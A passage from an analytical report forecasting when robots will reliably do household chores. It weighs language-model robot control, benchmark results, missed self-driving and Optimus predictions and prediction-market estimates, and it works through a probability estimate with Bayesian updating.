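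The resulting policies still depend on realistic simulations, which are hard to build for cloth and tight-fitting parts. A language model that can write a thousand simulated kitchens in a day solves the problem of variety, but the robot will still learn the wrong way to handle towels if the simulated ones don't fold like real ones.

### Could frontier models bypass the robot scaling curve?

On 17 August 2026, 17 days before Astra came out, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, which anticipated much of this. It starts from the observation that better language models had so far done little for robots. Robot models contain small vision-language models, which are already good enough to parse commands and recognise objects, so a larger one doesn't remove any bottleneck. Robot companies instead scale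 up their own models on their own data.

But on this argument, a language model above some threshold of ability might control robots itself or greatly improve how people train robot models. Either would bypass the companies' slow accumulation of movement data, so the scaling laws fitted to that data would underestimate future progress.

Astra is fairly strong evidence for the first half of this claim. For a while it outperformed specialised models such as π0.5 on RoboDojo, without a comparable number of robot recordings. By November, language models held first and second place on the index run by Playground, a company that ranks robot models (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Playground measures ability by the odds that a model beats π0. The leading model's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months.

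Odds can exaggerate an improvement. A model that goes from winning half its comparisons to winning 90% has improved its odds ninefold. Playground's other measure is easier to interpret. It is the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in the next three months, which is still a sharp acceleration. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

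Several roboticists doubt that models like Astra will take over robot control. Zeyu Shen of Princeton told Understanding Robots that Astra is too slow, doesn't react to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board. A robot would therefore need a small local model for when the internet connection fails, he said. Haoxiang You of Yale called Astra "not very useful" currently, though he said its abilities had shocked people. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

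Astra's first place on RoboDojo is also less impressive than it seems, because a few more tasks requiring precision could have put another model first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks and found that Astra did very well when the difficulty was mental, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, and badly when it was physical, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models showed the opposite pattern.

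This suggests that Astra's lead comes partly from understanding instructions, which the think tank said was no longer a bottleneck. Toropov's experience is also at odds with the think tank's claim, since he found it much harder to teach a vision-language-action model to pick out an object by name than to do it with separate recognition software. If small robot models are still weak at understanding, a larger language model can help immediately as a supervisor, without having to cross any threshold. The gains would stop once understanding was no longer the problem, and the robot would still have to get the puzzle piece into its recess.

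Progress on precise tasks is therefore the best evidence for deciding between the two views, and the recent figures support the think tank's. Playground found no measurable progress on these tasks in the year to August, followed by a 21-fold increase in the leader's odds of success in three months. For a robot that succeeded 10% of the time, that increase would mean succeeding about 70% of the time. But three months is a short period, and many of the tasks are simulated.

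The objections about speed and size apply to a language model that steers the robot, but hardly at all to one that trains the robot's policy beforehand. The second half of the think tank's argument is therefore more important for housework. That half would be much better supported if a policy trained this way, without human demonstrations, folded real towels in homes that nobody had simulated.

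## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Once forecasters know what controlled a robot, how often it succeeded and how new the place was to it, they still have to choose a number. They can judge better how far to trust new forecasts if they first look at how earlier forecasts about cars and robots that gave dates turned out.

### Self-driving cars

According to Understanding AI, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote that robot manipulation now feels the way self-driving cars felt in 2015. Dozens of start-ups were giving impressive demonstrations then, and senior people were predicting when the cars would arrive. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car with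 no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and car ownership to "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

None of this happened, and nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car. Google's project became Waymo, which has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and now operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

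*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, lists 20 dates that executives had given by 2017 for self-driving cars. Eighteen of the dates had passed, and none of those predictions had come true, even late. By the rule of three, a record of 0 out of 18 is consistent with executives meeting up to about 17% of such dates. The plausible range is wider, because the executives all underestimated the same problem and Brooks chose which dates to list. Even so, a date that an executive gives when there is excitement about an industry shouldn't count for much.

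Waymo grew very quickly once its service worked. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which repeats a TechCrunch report. Someone who concluded in 2021 that self-driving cars would always be late would have badly underestimated their progress over the next five years.

Waymo also depends on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and some stopped and sent requests for a remote worker to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and Brooks describes intersections full of waiting cars. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. For these reasons, Brooks doesn't accept that Waymo has delivered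 what the industry promised. Likewise, a robot in the sample question fails the trial if it calls a person for help.

The self-driving record is a better guide to when products arrive than to when a robot passes a test. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. He also recalls a safe ride in 2012 in a car from Waymo's predecessor, ten years before the San Francisco service. A taxi that crashed on one trip in a hundred could not carry the public, so the companies still had years of work to do once their cars could complete most trips. A household robot could pass the sample question's test while failing at one chore in ten.

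### Musk's dates for Optimus

Tesla's humanoid has the longest public list of missed dates. Fortune (2022) reported that the robot could go on sale as early as 2023, and Morris (2024) recorded two more sets of dates. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) compares the promises for 2025 with what Elon Musk later told investors. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) gives the newest date.

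| Date of the statement | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | On sale as early as 2023 | Missed |
| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Both missed |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | No outside deliveries by October 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, several thousand of them doing useful things | In January 2026, Musk said Tesla wasn't using them "in a material way" |
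| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |

Nearly eight months into 2025, Tesla had built only a few hundred of the 5,000 robots it was targeting for the year, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025), which cites The Information.

For about five years, Tesla has predicted that its first delivery to a customer was one or two years away. Even if it meets the new date, the wait since April 2024 will be roughly three times as long as Musk announced then. The new date is therefore very weak evidence of when the robots will arrive.

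Tesla's statements about its remaining problems are more useful, because a company has no reason to invent such problems. Musk told investors in October that the AI, the electromechanical design and the reliability all needed work, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. An engineer said the hand and the custom gears were the hardest parts of the hardware. These problems match the forearm failures that Figure found at BMW.

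Tesla also lacks training data. Lambert reports that it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". If 20,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would take six years to record the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's calculation. That is slow, but nobody had a plan close to that scale when Goldberg made the estimate.

### Brooks's record and his ten-year rule

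On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Many people thought he was very pessimistic. Eight years later, he judged that the predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In a summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) says that both product dates are in danger because nobody has demonstrated the skill even in a laboratory. He dismisses the homes in robot videos as film sets. Figure's later trials in 30 rented homes partly address this complaint, but they tested three chores, not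 whether a robot can cope with stairs.

Brooks's record is strong evidence that promoters were wrong, but weaker evidence about how long things will take. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who wrote 2100 for everything would also score well. One of his predictions seems to have failed in this way. He expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo had something that looked like one in San Francisco in 2024.

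He has also begun to score predictions before their deadlines. In the summer he declared himself right that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities at the end of 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in a year. By November it was already in 15, which reduced the growth needed to 3.3 times. He will probably still be right.

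In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks also gives the general rule that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time, and that each further nine of reliability takes another ten years. He argues that graduate students help a robot through a demonstration, while a customer has nobody to help on the 8,354th attempt. Engineers need years of use to discover the rare failures and design them out.

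If a demonstration fails half the time, reaching a 0.1% failure rate requires a 500-fold reduction, or about nine halvings. Under the rule, this would take ten years, so the failure rate would halve every 13 months. After that, a tenfold reduction per decade means that it would halve only every 36 months.

Brooks supports his claim with experience rather than data, and Dyna's towel folding is a partial exception to it. Learned robots were only starting to do delicate two-handed work in 2023, and within about three years Dyna's robots had folded 200,000 towels for paying customers. But customers accepted only 99% of the towels, which is short of Brooks's standard, and the towels were all much alike.

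### Forecasts that were too slow

Benjie Holson expected the hardest of his 15 chores to take robots a year or more, and Physical Intelligence did ten of the 15 in about three and a half months. When Scientific American asked whether this had changed his view of home robots, he said he used to think they were at least 15 years away and now thought at least six.

Holson probably went wrong by treating each chore as a separate problem. Physical Intelligence started from the same pretrained model for every chore, so one advance helped with all of them. In language modelling, fine-tuning a general model overtook training a separate model for each task during the last decade, and Epoch AI sees early signs of the same change in manipulation. If so, several household skills may arrive close together, and a forecaster who adds up the years needed for each one will predict dates that are too late.

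Forecasters have already changed their estimates on some questions. In October 2025, they gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 74% chance.

### Current forecasts and what they mean

Forecasters disagree on two questions with almost the same title. On the Manifold question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, the chance of a yes before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% that December. On Metaculus (2024), 53 forecasters had a median date of August 2032 as of October 2025. The middle half of their forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038, which implies a chance of about 30% before 2030. That is nearly 20 points lower than on Manifold, although neither group had much information that the other lacked.

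Small groups can also produce strange forecasts. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Customers installed about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2025. Even if every humanoid sold after that went to a home, annual sales would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year for five years to reach that total. Waymo's rides grew faster than that for two years, but Waymo already had a working service.

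The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports a survey in which AI experts estimated that robots could do 39% of domestic work by 2033, averaged over 17 tasks.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing of Unitree, October 2026 | One to two years | A humanoid does about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings |
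| Wang He of Galbot, 2026 | 2028 | Robots do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training |
| Elon Musk, October 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 74% before 2030 | A general-purpose robot that learns from video sells for under $20,000 |
| Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, December 2025 | 49% before 2030 | Someone credibly documents such a robot anywhere in the world |
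| Metaculus, October 2025 | August 2032 (median) | Someone develops a reliable, general household robot |
| AI experts in The Star, 2023 | 39% by 2033 | Share of household work that robots could do |
| Benjie Holson, after the first chores fell | At least six years | Home robots |
| Brooks, 2018 | 2030 at the earliest | An expensive product can get around almost any US home |
| Brooks, 2026 | Not before 2036 | Robots at work have hands that come close to human ones |

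The people who forecast the earliest dates sell robots. Brooks has a company too, but it makes wheeled warehouse machines, so he gains nothing if people believe in humanoids. Most of the forecasts are compatible because they are about different events. Tesla could deliver Optimus to a factory in 2027, somebody could sell a cheap robot that learns from videos in 2029, and Brooks could still be right about robot hands in 2036.

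### An answer to the sample question

The sample question asks whether one robot system will succeed in at least 90% of trials, over ten chores in 20 unfamiliar homes, by the end of 2028. The best starting point is Figure's result from September 2026, when its robot succeeded in 56% of trials in homes that were new to it. Failures have to fall from 44% to 10%. If they halve at a steady pace, the number of halvings is:

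> log₂(44 ÷ 10) = 2.1

At one halving every nine months, this takes 19 months and ends in April 2028. At one every 18 months, it takes 38 months and ends in November 2029. The deadline falls between those dates, and just meeting it would require one halving every 12 or 13 months.

Nobody has measured the real pace, because Figure's test is the only one of its kind and a single test can't show a trend. Brooks's rule gives 13 months at best, which would miss the deadline by a few weeks. Another rough guide comes from the ranking company Playground, whose leading robot model improved its odds of beating π0 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026. Going from 56% to 90% means a sevenfold increase in the odds of success. If those odds also grew 2.4-fold a year, the robot would need about 27 months, reaching 90% almost exactly at the deadline. Progress can be much quicker under controlled conditions.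 Generalist went from 64% to 99% in about five months, but on three chosen tasks with practice on each.

Figure's 56% is also a generous starting point, because Figure gave the robot more time than the sample question does, which is four times as long as a person takes. Someone who folds 120 towels an hour needs two minutes for four, so the robot would get eight minutes, but Figure allowed 12. Its limit for toys was also too long. Figure didn't publish the time of each trial, but if a quarter of the successes with towels and toys took too long, the success rate would drop to about 48%.

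Figure didn't test seven of the chores, including the greasy pan, the sandwich and the window. The table assumes that today's best robot would fail at them 90% of the time in an unfamiliar home. That number is a guess, since nobody has published such trials for most of these chores.

| Starting point | Failures now | Halvings to reach 10% | If failures halve every 9 months | If they halve every 18 months |
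|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's three tasks, as tested | 44% | 2.1 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| The same tasks with the stricter time limit | 52% | 2.4 | June 2028 | April 2030 |
| All ten tasks | 79% | 3.0 | December 2028 | March 2031 |

The method adds less than one halving of the failure rate to account for seven much harder chores, which seems too little. It treats a fall in the failure rate from 90% to 45% as equal to a fall from 20% to 10%, though a robot may need an entirely new skill for the first. The company would also want a margin for bad luck, so the robot needs a true success rate of about 93%. Someone then has to run 200 trials and publish the results. So even halving failures every nine months is probably a little too slow.

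The main way the answer could be yes is if the trend changes. Language models became much better at controlling robot arms within a few months in 2026, and they are starting to build simulations and train fast controllers. If failures halved every six months, the robot would reach 90% on all ten chores in early 2028, leaving time to run the test. The weights below are judgements, listed so that readers can change them.

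| Pace of improvement | Probability of this pace | Chance that a robot is good enough in time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures halve about every 18 months | 50% | 2% |
| About every 10 months | 30% | 25% |
| About every 6 months, because of language models or another new method | 20% | 60% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 1% + 7.5% + 12%, or about 20%. More than half of that comes from the row in which the trend changes, so the forecast depends more on the forecaster's view of language models than on any detail of Figure's trials.

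Somebody must also run the test. A company with such a robot would want to show it, but would normally choose its own chores and publish selected footage. The sample question requires ten particular chores and uncut video of every trial. Figure posted four hours of video for 420 trials. A 40% chance that somebody meets these conditions seems fair, though it may be generous unless the test becomes well known. The forecast is therefore 20% × 40%, or about 8%.

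Estimates of 35% and 60% for the two numbers give a forecast of 21%, while estimates of 10% and 25% give 2.5%. A forecast above 30% needs a good reason, such as news that a company has started to prepare for the test. The forecast also depends heavily on the deadline. Even the 18-month pace would bring failures down to 10% by the end of 2031, so the chance of a good enough robot by then would be well over half.

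### Updating on new evidence

A forecast made in December 2026 needs to change as results come in. The standard method is to compare how likely the new evidence would be if the answer were yes with how likely it would be if the answer were no. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

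Suppose a forecaster starts 2027 with the 20% chance that a robot will be good enough by the end of 2028. During the year, one company releases a new dance video, another films a clean run of a chore in its own laboratory, and a third publishes blind trials in unfamiliar homes, with clearly better results than Figure's. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if a robot will be good enough | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
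|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance video | 99% | 99% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Clean run in the maker's own laboratory | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Blind trials in unfamiliar homes | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 43% |

The dance video does not change the forecast, because companies will release such videos in 2027 whether or not robots are about to learn housework. The laboratory run is only slight evidence that success is near, since teams can already get almost any single chore to work in their own labs. The home trials change the forecast most, because a company whose robot did badly in strangers' homes would have trouble producing such results.

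If nobody publishes such trials, that is evidence too. The chance of a year without them is 50% if a robot will be good enough and 80% if not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.625 and the 20% estimate falls to about 14%. People often skip this step because missing results don't make the news. An estimate that rises with every good result but never falls when results fail to appear will drift upwards for no reason.

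Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. A forecaster might learn of the same home trials from the company's post, the chief executive's message and a newspaper article. Applying the ratio of 2.5 three times would raise the forecast from 20% to 80%, when it should be 38%. The table above may contain a milder form of this mistake. If one company used the same model for both the laboratory run and the home trials, the home trials already imply that the model works in the laboratory. The laboratory run then adds nothing, and the final figure should be 38% instead of 43%.

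Related evidence can be hard to recognise, for example when several start-ups film robots running fine-tuned versions of the same model. Figure's result is already included in the 20%, so a forecaster who first reads about it in 2027 shouldn't update on it again.

### Errors in both directions

Quoting only the optimistic end of a range makes the forecast date too early. A headline about Wang Xingxing's August 2026 forecast, for example, gave his best case of two to three years but not his worst case of ten.

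Forecast dates are also too early when someone treats an ability as if it were already in use. Denain and Rivière point out that software can be copied almost instantly, while factories have to build each robot from physical parts, so production would lag even if robots' abilities jumped overnight. One of the professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* makes the same point about employment: "If you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." Factory capacity doesn't affect the sample question, which prototypes can settle, but it should be the main factor in any forecast about jobs or sales.

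Forecasters who rely on outdated results predict dates that are too late. A forecaster who knew only that Claude Fable 5 had succeeded in 5% of Robocurve's block trials would have ruled out direct control by language models a few months before GPT-6 Astra reached 95%.

The self-driving comparison can also make forecasts too late. A robot that puts a towel in the wrong basket injures no one, and its maker can let it try again, so not every forecast needs an extra ten years. Understanding AI accepts that a humanoid's mistakes may be less likely to kill than a self-driving car's, though it expects the messiness of the real world to slow both technologies. The comparison fits a walking robot in a home with small children much better than a wheeled one folding laundry in an empty room.

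### What to watch for

Repeating Figure's test in unfamiliar homes with the same scoring would be most useful, because it would show the pace of improvement. If the failure rate falls from 44% to f% after 12 months, the halving time is 12 ÷ log₂(44 ÷ f) months.

| Success in a repeat in September 2027 | Halving time | When failures on the three tasks reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 29 months | November 2031 |
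| 76% | 14 months | February 2029 |
| 85% | 8 months | January 2028 |

A score of 85% would justify moving most of the probability in the answer above to the rows with faster progress, and 67% would nearly rule those rows out. Because homes differ, the score could be off by several percentage points, which could shift the implied dates by months.

The next most useful evidence would be any published success rate for wet chores in unfamiliar homes, because the table for the sample question uses a guess for that rate. If a robot succeeded at washing greasy pans in strangers' kitchens half the time, the starting point would be much better than the table assumes. Showing that a controller trained by a language model can fold real towels in new homes would matter about as much, because it would directly support the fastest pace.

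A steep fall in the hours of remote help that each NEO needs would say more about autonomy than any number of deliveries.

In October Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. The video should change the estimate about as much as a clean laboratory run would, unless Tesla also publishes how many attempts it took and whether anyone outside the company chose the tasks.
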